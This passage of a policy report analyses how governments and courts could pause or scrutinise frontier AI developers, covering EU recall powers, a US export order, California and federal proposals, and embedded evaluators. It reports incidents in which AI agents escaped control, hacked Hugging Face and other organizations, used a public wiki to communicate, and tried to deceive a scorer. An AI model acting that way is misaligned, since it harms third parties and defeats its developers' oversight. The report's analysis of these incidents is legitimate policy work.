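The AI Omnibus, an amending law, did not change the 2026 date. The EU signed it on July 8 and published it on July 24, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirms that the law postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The law also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole supervision of products that a developer builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A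 single regulator can therefore supervise both ChatGPT and the model behind it. Sorainen (2026) reports that on July 20 the Commission adopted detailed procedures for evaluating models.

### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one. Most had not already been talking to the office informally (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

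On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it. Four days later the same spokesman told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

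In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. OpenAI's case concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

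By early December, four months after gaining these powers, the Commission was still at the first step and had not announced a fine, restriction or recall. Staffing may become a constraint if it goes further. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 officials on the team the EU set up for this work. The EU's cybersecurity agency can help, and by September 10 it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

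The bigger obstacle is legal, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers the companies' tests. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved in the July attack, so the exemption fits that model well.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as from its release or use. The European Commission could argue from this that a company selling models in Europe must run its laboratory safely, though the argument is untested. It is stronger for an early version of a product that later goes on sale than for a prototype that never does.

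Even a recall would mostly affect the pace of deployment, as Italy's block on ChatGPT did, and only in Europe. But losing the whole EU would cost a developer far more revenue than losing Italy alone.

### The US order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department acted much faster. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice that can impose an export license requirement on a single company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export.

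Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, including Americans, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The company probably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. The government later allowed access for some trusted partners. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so it was influencing releases by request as well as by order.

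The Commerce Department ended the export restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had evaluated the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risks that a controlled technology will reach people who should not have it. Anthropic said Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

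The order therefore delayed deployment by less than three weeks. It probably also slowed the work of foreign researchers at Anthropic, who lost access to the company's best models unless they got a license. This effect is harder to judge because no published figures show how many people it involved or how much work they lost.

Anthropic would also have found the letter hard to challenge. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules that let companies sue over unreasonable agency action, so the company would have had to rely mainly on constitutional claims. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

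### What Anthropic and OpenAI told California

Anthropic described such a process in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated October 15, 2026. Newsom had signed an executive order in September that gave a working group two months to recommend stronger AI safety laws. The letter became public through Politico, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, summarizes it. The proposal has four steps:

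1. Independent evaluators assess a developer's models.
2. They report any serious risks to California's attorney general.
3. If the attorney general sees a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the state can ask a court to pause the model.
4. The court can stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it.

The fourth step makes this proposal broader than most existing law, because an order could slow research as well as releases. Anthropic also asked for outside auditors to work inside leading companies. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly, so auditors would have less reason to please the companies they audit.

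OpenAI sent its own recommendations on October 20. It supported shutdown controls and auditors who work inside the company, but not court orders to block risky models. Under its approach, a developer could switch a model off, and auditors might advise it to, but judges would gain no new power to require it. OpenAI was already fighting Florida's request for an order of that general kind, which may have made it reluctant to endorse such orders. No state was known to be seeking one against Anthropic.

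The companies agreed that developers should be able to shut models down. But Anthropic warned that a law about shutdowns alone could give false comfort, and it also favored narrower steps, such as turning off a single agent or cutting off one customer. The warning is reasonable, because the ability to shut models down would not have helped OpenAI in July until it knew its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

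California published its recommendations on November 18, and they go further than either company's proposal. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would:

- set baseline safety standards for all AI developers;
- require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment;
- have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
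- be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The cap resembles the ban on AI-directed research that four nonprofits have asked a San Francisco court to impose. A legislature could define the cap in more detail than a judge could and let an agency adjust it as methods change. The emergency power would let the state act without waiting for a court hearing, unless lawmakers required one.

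None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as an emergency, who can declare one, and how soon a developer gets a hearing.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

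Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. It would allow the federal government to block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

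Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. If they found an imminent risk of one of these kinds, they would have 72 hours to report it. According to 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, the department would then have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and other agencies could not halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on their own. The June export order is an obvious example of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

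In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so their technical judgment would carry no special legal weight. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm the model could cause without an order.

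Calvin's objection is a little overstated, because the court could not reach that stage without first finding an imminent risk of very serious harm. The high threshold is a bigger problem. 陈 points out that no publicly known AI incident has been serious enough to meet it. Because the test concerns the risk a model poses rather than past damage, the government could in theory act before a disaster. But it would need evidence that a billion-dollar loss was imminent, and by then there might be little time to go to court.

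The evaluators would also be less independent than the auditors in Anthropic's California letter, because they could certify themselves and developers could pay them directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who expects evaluators to compete by offering cheap audits that cause the least trouble.

The leaked draft also conflicts with the letter. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, whereas Anthropic had told Newsom that a California court should be able to do so. The draft would probably defeat the nonprofits' request for a freeze. California's suit over unauthorized access to computers might survive, because a judge could grant an order in that case without relying on catastrophic risk.

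Anthropic has since promised to revise the wording on state law. Hashim reports that the company's head of federal affairs said it was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirms the planned revision.

### Three routes to an order

A government that wants to stop a model can authorize a regulator to stop it, let officials ask a court to do so under a statute written for that purpose, or sue under general law, as Florida and California have done.

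| | Regulator's order | Court order under a specific statute | Court order under general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Commerce's June letter; an EU recall | Anthropic's California proposal | Florida's request to limit development |
| Speed | Hours if the law allows it, but months in the EU so far | Days or weeks if the statute sets deadlines | Usually months |
| Expertise | The regulator's own staff and testers | A judge with reports from evaluators | A judge with experts chosen by each side |
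| Standard of proof | Whatever the statute requires, which may be little | A defined danger, such as an imminent risk of mass injury | A probable breach of law, plus the other parts of the injunction test |
| Appeal | Usually after the order takes effect | After a hearing | After a hearing |
| Likeliest error | Halting a safe model | Missing a danger that the statute does not list | An order that fits the breach of law but not the danger |
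| Models used only inside the company | Only if the statute covers them | Yes, if the statute says so | Yes, if the internal conduct broke the law |

US safety law lets some inspectors act on a danger immediately and requires others to go through a court first. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out of the area immediately, and the mine's owner can contest the order afterwards. An inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory normally has to ask the Labor Department to seek an order from a federal court. Congress gave mine inspectors the stronger power because a mine can collapse or explode before a court can rule.

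An escaped AI agent can do a great deal of damage in an afternoon, before a court could hold a hearing, but there is time for one if a company plans to release a model in three weeks. A sensible law might therefore let a regulator order a pause of a week or two that ends automatically unless a judge extends it. The developer would lose little if the regulator was wrong.

The standard of proof for pausing a model should depend on what is at stake. Suppose a pause would cost a developer and its customers $100 million and would certainly prevent the harm. If the harm would be $1 billion, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 10%. If the harm would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A rule that requires the harm to be probable would therefore forbid many worthwhile pauses. But nobody can yet measure such small probabilities reliably for an AI model, and an overcautious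 regulator could use them to justify stopping almost anything.

Regulators have more expertise than judges, although the gap can be smaller than it looks. The AI Office can test a model itself and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, while a judge may never have seen a training run. But 38 officials there have to supervise dozens of companies, and a judge can make both sides' experts answer questions under oath. A specific statute can combine some of these strengths by giving the judge a report from evaluators who have worked inside the company. Anthropic's federal draft weakens this benefit by allowing no deference to the evaluators.

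A developer can challenge an EU recall in the EU's General Court, but the recall stays in force unless the judges suspend it. In a US lawsuit, the developer can normally argue its case before the court issues any order. That protects the developer from mistaken orders, but it also helps explain why Florida was still waiting for a ruling in early December.

An order's effect on the pace of research depends most on whether it can reach models that the developer has not released. The EU's powers probably do not cover most testing. The US export letter covered internal use, but only by foreign nationals. Anthropic's California proposal and the state's own recommendations would explicitly cover internal use and development. General law can also reach both, but only if a plaintiff proves that what happened inside the laboratory was unlawful.

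### How courts limit governments

Developers can also sue to block government actions. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction. In August a court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

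In a retaliation case, the company must show that officials punished it for speech that the Constitution protects. The government can usually win by proving that it would have taken the same action even without the speech. A regulator with test results showing that a model is dangerous would therefore have a good defense, even if the developer had publicly criticized it. The defense would be weak if the regulator had little technical evidence and acted soon after a political quarrel with the developer.

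The dispute helps to explain Anthropic's federal draft. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears unfair enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. That fear is understandable after a Pentagon blacklisting and an export order within four months. But Anthropic's victory in court showed that a court can punish retaliation without making every safety order hard to get.

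Musk's AI company, xAI, had less success in Minnesota. The state passed a law against "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the law violated freedom of speech and asked a federal court to suspend it before it took effect on August 1, 2026.

On July 31 the court denied xAI a temporary restraining order, a brief emergency injunction, because xAI had filed its motion almost three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. On September 4 the court denied a preliminary injunction, again mainly because of the delay. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court also found no irreparable harm and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. xAI appealed the same day.

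The court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, so the ruling does not settle whether the law is constitutional. It does show that a developer seeking an injunction has to meet the same test as the people who sue developers. A court could not blame a company for waiting if the order to withdraw its model came suddenly, and losing its main product would be a more obvious harm than losing the ability to generate nude images.

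### Federal attempts to override state law

Federal law could override a state's power to stop models, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute. The president cannot do so alone, and a federal agency can do so only within the authority Congress has given it.

The Trump administration has nevertheless tried several approaches, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws such as Colorado's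 AI Act where they conflict.

None of these steps cancels a state law. The task force can only ask judges to do so, and they would not have to accept the FTC's theory. The privacy group EPIC says the agency has no power to override state law. EPIC campaigns for stronger state rules, but its basic point about the president's authority is ordinary constitutional law.

Pressure from lawsuits can still change state laws. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a much narrower law in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled. Faegre Drinker describes the new version as scaled back after federal litigation. Colorado had already postponed the original act once before either suit, so the litigation was probably not the only reason for the change.

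The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable laws.

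The pending suits against OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition law would therefore have a good chance of surviving. California's proposed emergency shutdown power might survive too, because stopping a model is not obviously a matter of transparency, audits or reporting. The state's plan for mandatory independent testing would be less likely to survive, and without that testing the state might not know when to use the shutdown power.

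Trahan has since moved further towards preserving state laws. On November 19 she proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people better than the federal law would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted. Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult if a state allowed faster shutdowns but required fewer audits. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so her version has a better chance there than it did when she and Obernolte wrote the first draft.

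## Transparency as a remedy: disclosure, audits and open research

Officials with the power to stop a dangerous model must first learn that it is dangerous, and developers hold almost all the evidence. Plaintiffs and lawmakers therefore want to make developers share it. A transparency remedy can require a developer to report incidents and risks to an authority, publish safety information, give outside evaluators access, or publish its research or its models' weights (their parameters).

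Transparency orders vary widely in who gets to see the information. An incident report may reach only a few officials, but anyone, including the developer's rivals, can download published weights.

| Remedy | Who learns what | How it could slow development | How it could speed development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to an authority | Officials learn of accidents and risks, usually in confidence | Staff write the reports, and officials may use them to seek a stronger order | Other developers avoid the same mistake, if officials pass on the lesson |
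| Published safety information | Everyone learns how the developer tests its models and what it found | A bad result may embarrass the developer into delaying a release | Rivals learn which abilities are within reach |
| Outside evaluators | A few experts see internal evidence, and the public reads their conclusions | Staff give interviews, prepare data and check drafts | Evaluators may catch a fault before it ruins months of work |
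| Published research or weights | Everyone learns how to build the model, or gets the model itself | The developer loses revenue that depends on secrecy | Rivals can copy the work immediately |

### Musk's request for open research

Musk made the most far-reaching request. In his first complaint against OpenAI, filed in a San Francisco state court on February 29, 2024, he asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public. He also objected that OpenAI had kept GPT-4's design, hardware, training method and training computation secret.

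Musk dropped that case in June 2024 and sued in federal court in August. The second suit also sought to make OpenAI open-source its research findings, according to Fortune (2024). Musk's April 2026 request was much vaguer, mentioning "open research" without specifying whether OpenAI would have to publish papers, code or weights.

OpenAI's early documents only partly support the request. Under its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves the directors a lot of discretion. In his first complaint, Musk accepted that safety could justify secrecy. He had also replied "Yup" to a 2016 email, which OpenAI later published, in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told him that the organization should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

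Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued in 2024 that Musk wanted to exploit its work so that his new company, xAI, could catch up. Publishing OpenAI's methods would have helped xAI do so, whatever Musk's motives were. A rival whose training methods were six months behind OpenAI's would need roughly 2.4 times as much computing power to train an equally capable model. A full account of OpenAI's methods could remove most of that disadvantage once the rival's engineers had put them to use.

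Publishing weights would go further, because a rival would not need to train an equivalent model. It could sell access to OpenAI's model or use it as the starting point for a better one. OpenAI would lose customers and have less money for chips, so its research might slow down while the rest of the industry sped up. Academics could study the model much more closely, but no court could recall the weights if the model turned out to be dangerous.

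A judge could reduce these problems by ordering publication after a delay. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar in 2019, holding back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. After a year, rivals would gain much less from copying a model, because their own methods would have improved. But a year-old model that is good at hacking can still help hackers, who can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The judge would need experts to test each model before publication, and would then have to make the kind of technical decision that transparency remedies are supposed to avoid.

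The law also protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep confidential. A court enforcing a charity's promise of openness would have a stronger legal basis than a regulator that ordered a company to publish, but it would first have to find that the charity had made and broken such a promise.

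### California's dispute over incident details

California's experience with OpenAI is a stronger argument for compelled disclosure. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 losses of control but has not given it the details of every incident. The state wants to know about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" so that it can work out how to prevent more.

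A count alone doesn't help much with that. Investigators would need to know which systems the agents reached, how long they ran before anyone noticed, whether the same flaw recurred, and whether OpenAI told the people affected. If most of the episodes began with one poorly isolated service, a judge could order OpenAI to replace it. If employees repeatedly ignored warnings, the state would have a better case for outside supervision.

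OpenAI was more open with METR, but only about the July attack. Even detailed voluntary disclosure can therefore leave investigators unable to judge how common a problem is.

The public has seen only the state's description of how OpenAI answered its subpoenas, and OpenAI may have had legitimate objections. Some requests may have been too broad or covered legal advice, and a full account of an intrusion could reveal unfixed flaws in a victim's systems. These concerns justify limiting who sees the details, but most of them don't justify withholding the details from the attorney general.

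California's attorney general can ask a court to enforce an investigative subpoena, and a company that disobeys the court's order risks contempt. The lawsuit now gives the state another way to obtain information. Although the judge can allow only lawyers and experts to see the material, each side in a civil case can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. In a copyright case, for example, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI fought the order on privacy grounds but continued to release models.

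A useful order in California's case would define "loss of control" and give OpenAI perhaps 30 days to list every known episode. A senior officer would swear that the list was complete. An independent expert would then search a sample of the original logs for episodes that OpenAI had missed, as it initially missed the July attack.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California and New York have passed laws that require some disclosure without a lawsuit. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's law more closely, which they did in early 2026. Both laws impose their most extensive requirements on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

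| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What a large developer publishes | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
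| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general |

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the public cannot use California's open-records law to get the incident reports.

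SB 53 has a serious gap, because an incident can be alarming without meeting the law's definition of "critical". A loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The agents did try to deceive the scorer, but the state would have to show that the test was not designed to elicit such behavior and that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

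Enforcement has been limited. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. By early December no penalty under SB 53 was on public record, and California had brought its November suit mainly under older laws. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January.

The amendments also removed the RAISE Act's most restrictive provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law requires developers to disclose more but doesn't give New York new power to stop a release. Either law therefore probably has little direct effect on the pace of development, since a developer can write most of the required documents while testing a model.

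Anthropic wants California to require more frequent disclosure. In its October letter to Newsom, it proposed that large developers publish risk reports at least every six months, as Stanciuc notes. A fixed schedule would cover long periods in which a developer used powerful models internally but released nothing.

Developers may challenge some disclosure laws as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to report that an agent broke into a server is easier to defend because it calls for facts instead of opinions on a disputed subject. xAI challenged another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it.

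### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside experts can check things that a developer would leave out of its own report. Until recently, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about how closely a company watches its internal agents.

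METR tried a broader approach in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. The four competitors accepted the same evaluator at the same time, although the exercise lasted only a month.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work on that basis. The team's six members had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but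 it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

Redactions kept readers from checking most of the important evidence behind METR's first major report from this work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing.

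OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The published terms differ in ways that matter to a court thinking of ordering something similar.

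| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, with no end date announced | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it another way | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
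| What evaluators can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions or a refusal to confirm a statement affected their findings | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected their findings |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term. Under the same rule, the public might never have learned what an evaluator found about the unreleased model behind the July attack. The pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reduces the problem a little, because the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board will receive an unredacted report. Transluce can also raise access disputes with the committee.

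Apollo has the right to describe the limits of its work, so if OpenAI refused to confirm an employee's account, Apollo could report the refusal publicly and readers could draw their own conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's September promise of employee-level access. The criticism is fair given the published terms, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has described the program as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in 2027, but OpenAI could decide to offer less.

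### The case for transparency remedies

These remedies are attractive mainly because they cause little direct delay. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. If Anthropic had assigned one full-time employee to help each evaluator, the help would have taken about half a year of one person's work, which is tiny for a company with thousands of employees. By comparison, even a one-month halt would stop all of them from working on new models.

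Disclosure also gives plaintiffs and judges evidence for later orders. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that the ban on AI-directed research requested by the nonprofits could slow a developer substantially. A detailed incident log could help California win a narrow order on containment, or help OpenAI show that its new safeguards had stopped the escapes and that no order was necessary.

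Transparency also lets outsiders correct misleading safety claims. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, where it gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

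Anthropic's statement was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised a more serious disagreement. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's customers, investors and regulators could not have learned this from the public report alone.

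A judge who orders disclosure has fewer technical questions to decide, because it is much easier to determine whether a developer filed a report on time than whether its next model is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A court could apply this by ordering OpenAI to state, for example, that its agents cannot reach the internet during hacking tests, and letting an expert try to disprove the claim. The judge would still have to settle disputes over access and redactions, but not invent a safety standard.

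### Which objections survive

Information alone does not stop a dangerous project. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank examiner has a stronger position than METR, because a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave.

A court order would meet part of this objection, since the developer could not end the access when it disliked the results. The order should also specify who receives a serious warning and what that person can do. For instance, an evaluator could send an unredacted report to the attorney general, who could ask the same judge for an urgent hearing. The objection still applies to the voluntary programs and to SB 53, which lets California collect a penalty but gives it no new power to pause a model.

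An evaluator's independence is harder to guarantee than its access. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but evaluators may still soften their criticism if they need the developer to invite them back. A court can reduce that pressure by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fund like the one Anthropic proposed to California. However, there are so few qualified evaluators that many will know people at the companies they examine.

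Audits on the scale of METR's work do little to distract researchers. The burden would grow if California, New York, the EU and several private plaintiffs each demanded separate interviews and different documents. The best solution is a common report that every authority accepts, with follow-up questions only where their legal duties differ. An order should also avoid open-ended documentation work like Microsoft's. With those limits, staff time is not a good reason to refuse an audit.

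Leaks are a more serious problem. Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working with two laboratories at once. These would make leaks less likely, but employees may speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague watches, and the ban would leave fewer of the already scarce experts available. Waiting periods between assignments and secure computers on the company's premises would interfere less with evaluations.

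Reuters also points out that an evaluator may need to reveal a trade secret to explain a danger. If the developer decides what to redact, it can remove the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion. A court could let a neutral expert rule on each redaction within a week, send the complete report to the authority, and publish as much as possible. That would protect most secrets and still let officials act, but the public would have to trust the people who had seen the full report.

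The risk of spreading dangerous knowledge depends on what the developer must disclose. A developer can report a successful attack without publishing the code, or wait until the victim has fixed the flaw, but it is harder to remove dangerous abilities from a model's weights. The risk is therefore a decisive objection to ordering immediate publication of the most capable models, but not to requiring confidential incident reports.

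Disclosure duties can also discourage developers from looking for problems. OpenAI's count of its own losses of control became evidence against it, and a company that kept poorer records might have had less to admit. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that is slow to notice incidents has longer to report them.

Disclosure orders work best when they require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. An order could prescribe how a developer must monitor its agents, let outsiders stage escapes without warning staff to test whether they notice, and set a larger penalty for failing to look than for reporting a failure. In a related system in US aviation, pilots who report unintentional violations to NASA within ten days usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. An AI version could spare developers from fines for accidents they report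 promptly, while leaving courts free to order repairs. Developers would still have some incentive to avoid finding or reporting accidents, because an honest report could lead to bad publicity or a lawsuit from the victim.

Rivals will also learn from some disclosures. They gain little from knowing that an agent escaped through a package store, and may avoid the same mistake. They could gain much more from details of how a developer trains its models or gets AI to do its research, which is why Anthropic redacted those details. Confidential reporting solves most of this problem, but open research has no comparable solution because its purpose is to let others use the work. Someone who wants to slow the arrival of more capable AI should therefore oppose Musk's version of transparency even while supporting California's, unless the order covers only safety research or models that rivals have already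 overtaken.

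## Fines, damages and the cost of litigation

A fine or an award of damages slows a developer's research only if the developer then buys fewer chips or employs fewer researchers. A company with plenty of cash has little reason to do either, because a model that was worth building before a $1 billion fine is still worth building afterwards. Fines and damages have more effect when the developer can't replace the money it pays, when each new model adds to the bill, or when nobody can tell how large the bill will be.

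### The main sums

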